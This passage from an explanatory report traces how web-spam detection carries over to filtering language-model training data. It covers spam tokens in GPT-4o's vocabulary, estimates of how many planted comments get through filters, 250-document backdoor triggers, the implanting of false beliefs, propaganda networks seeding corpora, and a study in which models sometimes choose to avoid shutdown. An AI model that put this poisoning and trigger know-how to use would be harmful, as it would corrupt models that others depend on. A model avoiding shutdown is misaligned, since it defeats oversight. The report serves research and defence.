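Search companies also looked for spam in the text of pages. For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) drew 17,168 English pages at random from 105 million collected for MSN Search, then Microsoft's search engine. They inspected each page and judged 2,364 (13.8 percent) to be spam. The true share on the web was probably higher, since the MSN crawler already avoided some spam.

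They then looked for measurable differences between spam and other pages, many of which came from how spammers produced text. Some spammers ran words together, as in "freemp3", to match queries typed without spaces. Words on a typical page averaged five letters, but half of the pages that averaged eight were spam, and every sampled page that averaged ten was spam. Other spammers repeated a page's content to raise its keyword count. Repetitive text compresses well, and 70 percent of the pages that compressed to a quarter of their size or less were spam.

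Spammers also filled pages with words picked at random from a dictionary. These pages contain fewer common words like "the" and "and" than normal text. On the average page in the MSN collection, the 200 most common words made up 36 percent of the text, and pages with a much lower share were more likely to be spam. A spammer could defeat this test by repeating one common word many times, so Ntoulas and colleagues also measured how many different common words each page used.

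The best single feature, compressibility, identified only 27.9 percent of the spam. The team therefore combined all the features in a decision tree, a series of questions about a page in which each answer determines the next question. They improved it by boosting, which trains a sequence of trees, giving extra weight to pages that earlier trees got wrong, and classifies each page by a vote of all the trees. In tests on pages held back from training, the boosted classifier identified 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2 percent. It wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 other pages, or 1.3 percent, so about one in eleven of the pages it flagged was not spam.

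### The same measurements in training pipelines

Developers who filter Common Crawl for training now measure several of the same things that spam detectors did. Google used simple rules to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, one of the most widely used filtered versions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists many of those rules. Another influential set comes from Gopher, an early large language model from DeepMind. Graf and colleagues list the rules that a current pipeline used to filter *Olmo 3*'s web data.

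| Property of the text | Spam findings of Ntoulas and colleagues | Rules for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Spam was more common among long pages | C4 drops pages with fewer than five sentences; *Olmo 3* drops very short and very long pages |
| Word length | Long average word length suggested spam | *Olmo 3* sets limits on word length |
| Repetition | Highly compressible pages were mostly spam | Gopher and *Olmo 3* drop pages with too much internal repetition |
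| Common words | A low share of common words suggested spam | *Olmo 3* requires at least two very common words |
| Particular phrases | The classifier checked for 20 phrases, such as "privacy policy" | C4 drops pages with "lorem ipsum" filler text or any word from a list of obscenities |

The filters closely resemble spam detection in how they use repetition and word length, but they treat page length differently because their purpose is different. Ntoulas and colleagues found more spam among long pages, because spammers added words to match more queries. C4's developers removed short pages, along with every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in punctuation, mainly to clear away menus and other boilerplate, which matter little in detecting search spam.

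Training pipelines also typically drop a page for failing any one rule, whereas Ntoulas and colleagues combined weak clues because each one alone would either miss most spam or flag many legitimate pages. Developers can accept more mistakes because they don't need any particular page. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the rules alone left 13 percent of the original text in *DataComp-LM*'s pipeline. Deduplication and a learned classifier reduced that to 2.1 percent.

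*Beam Model Technical Report* found that Gopher-style rules at their usual settings mistakenly removed a lot of high-quality technical text. A page of code or equations has odd symbols and repeated lines, so a rule meant for prose can misclassify it as junk. The Beam team sorted pages by subject before filtering and applied some of the rules for code only to pages that also had a low quality score, in effect going back to combining clues.

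### Descent or resemblance

Some links between search and training data are well documented. Common Crawl took ranking data from blekko and the idea for its present ranking from Common Search. In its 2011 post, Common Crawl also said that it detected near copies by comparing overlapping word sequences, as search engines do.

The text rules can also be traced through earlier AI projects. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German language model, notes that FineWeb and another large corpus, RedPajama-V2, use rules like C4's, and that RedPajama-V2 and the first Dolma corpus use rules like Gopher's. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, *DataComp-LM*'s repetition filter came from Gopher. *Olmo 3* took its rules from *DataComp-LM*.

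It is much less clear that C4's or Gopher's developers borrowed from research on web spam. Gopher's developers justified the repetition rule on the grounds that "excessive repetition is often linked with uninformative content", which is an argument about usefulness rather than manipulation. Anyone who reads enough raw web text will notice that junk is repetitive, so they could easily have arrived at the same test without drawing on spam research.

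The blocklists of web addresses have a partly different origin. Baack traces one used for RefinedWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, to the University of Toulouse, which compiled 4.6 million addresses mainly to regulate internet use in schools. The *Olmo 3* team used the RefinedWeb and FineWeb blocklists, but these removed only about 1 percent of its pool, while rules about the text did most of the filtering.

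The rules come from spam detection, where designers expect opponents to adapt. Ntoulas and colleagues considered how a spammer would evade the common-word test and added a second measurement. The corresponding rule in *Olmo 3* requires two common words in the whole document. This removes lists of product codes, but a publisher who knows the rule can satisfy it with one short sentence.

### Gambling and pornography in GPT-4o's vocabulary

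Spam written for search engines has affected at least one major family of models. A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it appears very often in that sample, so outsiders can use the vocabulary as some evidence about text they cannot see.

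OpenAI released GPT-4o, with a new vocabulary, on 13 May 2024. The next day, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed its 100 longest Chinese tokens. Only three were phrases people use in everyday conversation, MIT Technology Review reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). The rest came from gambling and pornography. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". The vocabularies of the earlier GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not have this problem.

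The spam in GPT-4o's tokens probably got there through a familiar search spam technique. Spammers insert adverts into content farms, and sometimes into legitimate sites, so that search engines index the adverts and show them in unrelated searches. Google had indexed a page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site whose name also appeared in at least five GPT-4o tokens. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions, so how the spam entered its data is unconfirmed.

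Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined GPT-4o's whole vocabulary. Six experts classified all its Chinese tokens of three or more characters, of which there were more than 1,600. They assigned 219 to pornography and 459 to gambling, together about 41 percent. The figure in the conference version's abstract is 23 percent, but the table in that version has the same counts. No other vocabulary they examined was nearly as polluted. In the one shared by several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, for example, unwanted tokens of all kinds made up 1 percent. OpenAI kept using GPT-4o's vocabulary, and Zhang and colleagues noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had the same one.

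These tokens impair the models. GPT-4o correctly explained 88 percent of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 44 percent of the polluted ones. When asked just to repeat a token, it succeeded 96 percent of the time with ordinary tokens and 54 percent with polluted ones. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that he had used such tokens to get GPT-4o to answer forbidden questions, though he did not publish the tests. The spammers were presumably trying to attract gamblers and viewers, not to weaken a language model's safeguards.

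It is less certain how much spam GPT-4o itself was trained on. Developers often build the tokenizer early and may filter its training text less carefully than the model's. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told the magazine that if a phrase is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's, the model never learns what the phrase's token means. This would explain GPT-4o's failures even if OpenAI had removed most of the spam before training the model.

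Zhang and colleagues think the spam was also in the model's training data, but absent from the later stages of training. They observe that a model given one polluted token tends to respond with others, which suggests that the tokens appeared together in its training data. Tokens are numbered roughly from most to least frequent, so the researchers used the number for a Japanese pornographic actress's name to estimate that pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary, her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. This is good evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer, but it cannot show that OpenAI trained the model on the same mixture.

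The evidence for mC4, a public multilingual counterpart of C4, is more direct. Zhang and colleagues checked the suspect phrases against the corpus itself and found that 2.14 percent of its Chinese text was polluted. One page from a Chinese news site was mostly ordinary text but had spam at the top and bottom, with one gambling phrase appearing 67 times. A filter applied to the page as a whole can miss such spam if enough ordinary text surrounds it. Filtering for the repeated phrase could remove the spam and keep the news.

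### Why fluent text passes

GPT-4o's spam tokens were easy to recognise because the spammers had repeated the same phrases so often. A persuasive article need not have any such flaw. One of Ntoulas and colleagues' more advanced features shows why rules of this kind fail against it. They divided each page into overlapping sequences of, say, three words, and calculated how rare those sequences were on average:

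rarity = −(1/k) × Σ log P(sequence)

Here k is the number of sequences on the page, and P is a sequence's share of all sequences in the collection. The median page scored 18.5. Spam was more common at both extremes, probably because repeated phrases gave low scores and random words gave high ones. Ordinary prose scores in between, regardless of its content.

The bridge article with the wrong engineer's name has 1,000 words, so it has 998 three-word sequences. If the surname occurs ten times, well spaced, changing it alters 30 of them. If the false name makes each of those sequences ten times as rare, each contributes an extra 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The page's average then rises by 30 × 2.3/998, or about 0.07, which is far too little to separate the article from a true one. Its word length and share of common words would hardly change either.

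Tests on decoys for AI crawlers show the same weakness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran archived pages through reproductions of well-known training pipelines. FineWeb's filters kept only 3.0 percent of the gibberish pages from the Nepenthes maze, though one such page reached the released corpus. But the filters from StarCoder2, a model for writing code, kept 93.6 percent of the code from Poison Fountain, even though an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the samples. The code looked normal, so rules based on appearance rarely rejected it.

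Planted comments pass the filters for a related reason. A comment of ordinary length and wording barely changes a page's averages, so whether it gets through depends mostly on the article above it. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that planting comments made no significant difference to how many pages passed.

Ntoulas and colleagues would ideally have checked grammar and meaning as well, but the software of 2006 required too much computation to run on every page. Developers can now run some of those checks. But a grammar check would not catch fluent text, and even a model that interprets the bridge article perfectly would need another source to verify who designed the bridge. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore recommends that developers check whether content is correct or where it came from.

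## Ranking at the top versus merely being included

For someone planting text in a training corpus, getting it past the filters is most of the work. A search spammer must also get a page to outrank the others that answer the same query.

### Rank and threshold

Suppose 5,000 pages match a search for cheap running shoes and the first page of results has room for ten. A spam page earns little unless its score is among the ten highest. If a rival page improves, the spam page drops even if it hasn't changed. A second page by the same spammer may just push out the first.

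A curation pipeline compares each page with a threshold, so 4,000 of the 5,000 pages could enter the corpus together. If someone places text on N pages, each with inclusion probability p, the expected number in the corpus is N × p. Doubling N doubles that number, and other publishers can do little to reduce it.

Real pipelines involve some competition. *DataComp-LM* kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages, so whether a page was kept depended partly on the others' scores, but there were billions of pages and no single other page mattered. Near copies also compete, because deduplication keeps only one.

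### From 186,000 pages to 250 comments

Graf and colleagues put p at about 0.13 percent for comments on other people's sites. They had searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections, and their planted comments averaged 37.5 words. The 5.5 percent pass rate for filtering combines three stages. Rules on addresses, length and repetition kept 28.8 percent of the pages, the English filters kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality thresholds 47.1 percent of the rest. With the three factors in the estimate, an attacker who wants 250 comments in the corpus would have to try

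N = 250 / (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 186,000 pages

Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues put the likely range at 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The true number may be near the top of that range. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections let people post without an account. An attacker who posted only on pages like these would have to visit about 820,000 pages in total.

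Search spammers put much of their effort into raising a page's score. To test whether similar effort would help comments get through training-data filters, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. The revisions did not significantly improve survival. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its topic, and better writing does not help a page that clears the threshold by that much.

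Buying adverts would not work as an alternative to posting comments, even though an advertiser can reach many sites without each owner's approval. Common Crawl does not run the scripts that load adverts, and Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million slots in its pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, three-quarters of the slots held adverts in separate frames, whose content stays out of the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent contained text, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray code. Buying adverts would therefore fail even if the crawler ran scripts.

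Rewriting pages before training hinders some attacks much more than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting, but only 1.2 percent of the triggers followed by random characters did. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker using such a trigger would need about 15 million pages to place 250 working copies.

### What the planted comments did

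Graf and colleagues tested whether included comments change a model by training models of five sizes on *Olmo 3*'s web data, mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring that company than to the same statements with the names swapped. Models trained without the comments did so slightly more than half the time.

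The table shows the increase for the smallest and largest models, averaged over three pairs of companies. The comment counts are estimates that assume 50 tokens per comment.

| Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Approximate number of comments | Increase in base model | Increase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 500 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,200 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
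| 65 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,400 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 104,000 | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 1,040,000 | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

In the base models, the effect follows the number of comments more closely than their share of the corpus. About 10,000 comments moved the large model slightly more than 5,000 moved the small one, although their share of the corpus was only a tenth as large. Adding comments beyond about 50,000 made almost no difference.

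These doses are much larger than 250 comments. At the estimated inclusion rate, placing 10,400 comments would take about 7.7 million pages. Most of the effect disappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Comments written as plain prose, without question-and-answer labels, are the hardest to filter, but they left no measurable preference in the largest model after fine-tuning. The models were tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether larger ones would keep even less of the shift.

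### Why 250 documents can be enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested a hidden trigger that makes a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

The team trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for larger models. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

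The team found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when the poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The lack of competing text probably matters too. A language model learns what usually follows a given piece of text. Suppose n seeded passages continue a phrase one way and m other passages continue it another way. The seeded share is then

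n / (n + m)

No ordinary page contains the trigger, so m is zero and the share is 1, however large the corpus becomes. If the seeded passages make a claim about Boeing, m is very large and tends to grow with the corpus.

The 250 documents are therefore a poor guide to how much text it takes to change a belief. They are not a close guide to comments either, because they averaged 1,680 tokens each, more than 30 times the length of Graf and colleagues' comments. A comment that long and full of random tokens would probably make its page less likely to pass the filters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the trigger survives the fine-tuning that commercial models go through, and further training on clean text weakened the switch to German.

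### Claims that other pages contradict

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested false claims in direct competition with true ones. They continued training four existing models on a mix of true and false answers to 52 general-knowledge questions, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when 10 percent of the text was false, and 27 to 33 percent of the time when half of it was. The rate passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of the text was false.

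The truth had an advantage because the models had already learned the right answers in their original training. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, even though the models had presumably read the common ones more often. With so few questions this may be chance, but it is a reason to treat n / (n + m) as only a rough guide.

A model may also favor the truth when correct answers are no more common than wrong ones in its training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main test, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct answer 59 percent of the time. The paper says this preference might fail when, for example, the errors are internally consistent. An organized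 campaign would produce such errors because it repeats one false claim.

Simply adding documents has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts had a belief rate of 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500. These figures show no jump like the one Souly and colleagues saw with triggers, which failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250.

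Training on many more false documents can have a stronger effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false claim and as many ordinary web pages. The model usually stuck to a plausible false claim even when another model argued against it over several turns. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, held up much less well. The claim in the bridge article would count as plausible, since few readers know who designed the bridge and few pages mention it.

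### How much text about AI changes a model

Someone who wants to change a model's picture of AI systems has to compete with the large amount of text people already write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding one amount of text, about 1 percent of all training tokens. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Two of the models received extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

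The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked what an AI assistant would do. Each scenario had an aligned choice, such as accepting shutdown, and a misaligned one, such as avoiding it. The extra documents covered only some of these scenarios.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
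| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about AI behaving well had far more effect than those about AI behaving badly. One possible reason is that the web already contains plenty of fiction and commentary about dangerous machines, so adding more changes the balance very little, while detailed accounts of an AI choosing well under pressure are rare. The lower rates after the team removed text about AI are consistent with this explanation.

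One percent came to 5.5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Each set contained more than 7 million documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate, placing that many through comments would take about 5.5 billion pages, more than twice the size of Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. A developer can easily add that much text, but an outsider would struggle to do so.

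Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of text that works, and less might be enough. Models that received a tenth as much synthetic text, all near the end of training, changed at least as much before fine-tuning. But an outsider cannot choose when a developer uses a page. The team also leaves open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for larger models.

The effect of the good stories largely survived fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad stories throughout also behaved better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, although bad stories added only late in training had a more lasting effect.

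### Pravda, Doppelgänger and Glassbridge

The best-known suspected case of corpus seeding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish and translate pro-Kremlin material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open language model, reports that a French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Researchers inferred from its behaviour that the articles were meant for AI systems rather than people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

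In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) checked how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. In *Pravda in the pipeline*, it reports that the archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site did not need to rank first for anything to be included. It gives crawlers a full list of its pages, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had also begun to rate the domain more highly.

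DFRLab could not test whether those pages had affected a model. It needed a large base model, because fine-tuning can hide what a model memorized, and the training data for the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023. DFRLab tested older operations instead, by giving the model the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued the article word for word.

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
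|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages, because a script loads the text | Nothing reproduced |
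| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | At least one reproduced almost word for word |

The outcome clearly did not depend on the number of archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed the RRN site, or the model may have been trained on its articles without memorizing them. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, and other sites often reprint press releases and news articles. A model could also learn a claim from 10,000 differently worded pages without being able to reproduce any of them, so the test can't show that Doppelgänger had no influence.

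DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The evidence for the first claim is good for Common Crawl, but the prediction about future models is less secure. If 5.5 percent of the 40,000 pages passed a filter, 2,200 would remain, far more than 250. However, most Pravda articles are about the war in Ukraine and other subjects that already have an enormous amount of English text online. DFRLab reasonably expects a larger effect in languages with less text online.

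Developers can remove known sites by name. The TildeOpen team excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier developer who had filtered out state propaganda this way. But blocking domains doesn't remove claims that are repeated on other sites. DFRLab's earlier investigation, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources, so the network's claims can also enter training data through Wikipedia.

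### NewsGuard's 33 percent and the data void

Most public alarm about the network came from chatbot tests. The misinformation tracker NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. According to Gizmodo, they debunked the claims in another 48 percent of answers and gave no real response in 18 percent.

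A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, they reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Some of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, and its researcher McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that these were more likely to elicit false information, though innocent questions sometimes did too. Alyukov and colleagues included claims that major news outlets had already debunked. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their study is small, and the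 rate varied by chatbot, reaching 13.5 percent for Gemini.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", a term from research on search engines for subjects that reliable sources barely cover. When a chatbot searches for an obscure claim and finds only Pravda pages, it uses those. Almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream reporting. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

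This convincingly explains how the pages got into the answers, but it does not rule out manipulation. A publisher who floods the web with articles on every subject will fill some voids without aiming at them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but think Pravda republishes too indiscriminately to be doing so.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) later tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large using only questions about data voids. It reports that the models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers, though many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 percent. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, and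 its answers ranged from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence.

The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's October 2026 election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. Pravda accounted for 1 percent of these citations, far behind openly Russian state outlets. Hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which a lack of information does not easily explain. But a subject that is well covered in Latvian may have much less independent coverage in Russian, so the lack of information may depend on the language as well as the subject. The assistants' design matters too. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) gives rates for answers in Russian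 that range from 16.8 percent for OpenAI's search service to 57.5 percent for Gemini.

All of these studies tested assistants that can search the web, so none isolates what the models learned in training. Rank matters again when an assistant searches, because it reads only the first few results. One false page among them may be enough to mislead it. In a simulation in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents accepted a false claim 88.1 percent of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated.

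### Competing for a share

Someone who plants a claim in a training corpus competes for a share of the text on a subject rather than for a single top place. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. Accurate pages can therefore dilute a false claim even if no filter removes it.

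The number of pages an attacker must publish to gain a large share of the text depends on the subject. Suppose five pages in the corpus name the bridge's real engineer. The attacker needs 45 pages in the corpus to make up nine-tenths of the text on the question, which is about the level at which most answers changed in *Layer of Truth*. If 5.5 percent of the attacker's pages get into the corpus, the attacker must publish about 820, fewer than the 1,000 that Common Crawl allows from a single unknown domain. In a search engine, one well-linked accurate page could still rank above all of them.

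For a subject with 100,000 accurate pages, an attacker would have to publish more than 16 million pages and get 900,000 of them included to reach the same share. Graf and colleagues warn that smaller languages are more exposed because an attacker can more easily saturate the text available in them. A developer could watch for the same imbalance by looking for obscure subjects where most of the text is new and comes from only a few sites.

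## Click and query data that training crawlers lack

Even when a spam page reaches the top of the search results, searchers may skip it, or open it and leave within seconds, and the search company records what they do. These records of queries, clicks and returns to the results are called engagement signals, and a training crawl contains none of them.

### What clicks tell a search engine

Suppose two pages about bicycle repair each get 1,000 clicks from the same query. Most of the first page's visitors never return to the results, while 800 of the second page's visitors come back within ten seconds and choose another result. The second page probably disappointed people, even though the two pages may use nearly the same words.

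Search companies say little about how they use this evidence. The best public account comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought in 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out the remedies.

Google keeps a huge query log called Glue. For each search, Glue records the words, language, location and device type, what the results page showed, and what the user clicked and hovered over, and for how long. Part of this data belongs to Navboost, a system that a Google engineer described in court as "just a giant table". Navboost adds up clicks on web results for each query.

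Google trains Navboost on 13 months of searches from users worldwide. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. The extra data helps most with rare queries, which a small search engine may never have seen.

The U.S. Department of Justice's trial exhibit *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes from a call that Hyung-Jin Kim, who spent years developing Navboost, had with Google's lawyers and expert witness. Kim named three fundamental signals of a page's relevance to a query: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long users stayed on the page before returning to the results). Developers who train on Common Crawl have the body and can get the links, but they lack the click data.

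Google also uses clicks to tune its other signals. According to Kim, engineers set most signals by fitting a curve to data such as page content, clicks and human ratings. Developers of training corpora have no click data, so they usually tune their filters against a language model's ratings or the test scores of small models.

Newer ranking systems need less click data. RankEmbed, a language-understanding model that Google trains on search logs and human ratings, gives better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the data. Notes in another exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice suggest that a few hundred pairs of queries and results would be enough to approximate some of Google's signals. Google had an interest in making its signals sound easy to copy, because it was trying to avoid sharing data.

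### What Google has to share

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to give qualifying competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, once measures to protect users' privacy are in place. Google must also give them one snapshot of information about the pages in its index, including when it first saw each page and the page's spam score. Google may charge only what it costs to supply the data.

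The court refused to make Google share its scores for page quality and popularity. It found that quality scores depend mostly on sources other than user behaviour, and that the government had not shown how much the popularity score depended on user data. Kim's notes describe the popularity signal only as using data from Chrome, Google's browser.

In December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) issued another opinion on the remedies, and Google appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* reports Google's argument that the index data would let spammers reverse-engineer some of its algorithms. Search Engine Journal relays a similar warning that spam would be hard to stop if spammers obtained the spam signals.

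These remedies are meant to help rivals build search engines. An AI company could qualify as a rival, and OpenAI's witness told the court that Google's index data would speed up work on OpenAI's own index. A spam score for each address would also help filter a training crawl. But a single snapshot would not cover pages published afterwards, and someone planting content in a training corpus can always publish new pages.

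### The case for clicks as an independent check

Training crawls arguably lack important evidence about spam because they don't include clicks, which are harder to fake than a good page. Convincing fake clicks have to look like the behaviour of many different people, so click data can expose spam that passes every check on its text. A developer who has only a crawl has to judge a page mainly by things its publisher controls.

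In 2011, Google checked Panda against the sites that Chrome users had blocked, a kind of independent evidence that AI developers lack. Google's *New Chrome extension* (2011) had described such blocks as a signal the company was exploring to detect content farms. But the 84 percent match that Google (2011) reported would have meant very little if Google had already used those blocks to build Panda.

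Once Google began using some blocks in ranking that April, people also had a reason to cheat. Fortune's *Did google just crowdsource webspam removal* (2011) had already noted that demoting commonly blocked sites would create an opportunity for abuse. A company could, for instance, ask its staff to block a competitor's site.

Developers could run a similar check without using anyone's search history. They could ask a few thousand people which sites they would never want to see again, keep the answers from whoever builds the filter, and count how many of those sites the filter removes. They should also count how many well-liked sites it removes.

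### Where the argument weakens

Fake clicks are common in online advertising, where website owners have used bots and paid workers to inflate their income. Faking a visit in a website's log is especially easy. For example, the busiest crawler on Silvers's decoy site was disguised as a Chrome browser. Faking a click in Google's log is harder because the spammer has to run the search on Google's page without looking automated.

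The number of fake searches a spammer needs also depends on how popular the query is. If people run a search 100,000 times a month, about 11,000 fake searches would make up a tenth of the total. If they run it 20 times a month, five would make up a fifth. Clicks are therefore weakest as evidence on obscure subjects, where a planted claim also has the least competition.

Clicks measure whether a page satisfied people, and a false page can satisfy them. Someone who looks up who designed a bridge and reads an article that credits the wrong engineer will have no reason to return to the search results. Navboost could not distinguish that reader's clicks from those of someone who had found the right name.

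Google uses more than clicks to decide which sites to trust. Kim's notes describe a separate quality score that represents trustworthiness and depends largely on the site rather than the query. Kim started the page quality team around 2008, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and Google had "a huge problem" with them. This suggests engagement signals had not solved the problem, perhaps because a thin article can hold a reader's attention long enough to look useful.

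A page also needs visitors to collect clicks. Most pages planted for a training crawl would have almost none, as would many honest pages about local history or rare diseases, so even Google's full log would not separate the two groups. Users would not have blocked the planted pages in 2011 either, since they can only block sites they have come across.

Engagement signals would help most with pages that attract visitors but disappoint them. Quality classifiers already remove much of this material, though they may miss fluent machine-written articles that lack substance. Click logs would give a developer little help with false claims on pages that nobody visits.

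### Companies with both logs and models

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all train models and also run services that record what people search for or ask. However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on click and query data. Google had considered it and decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said much the same at trial about their companies' base models.

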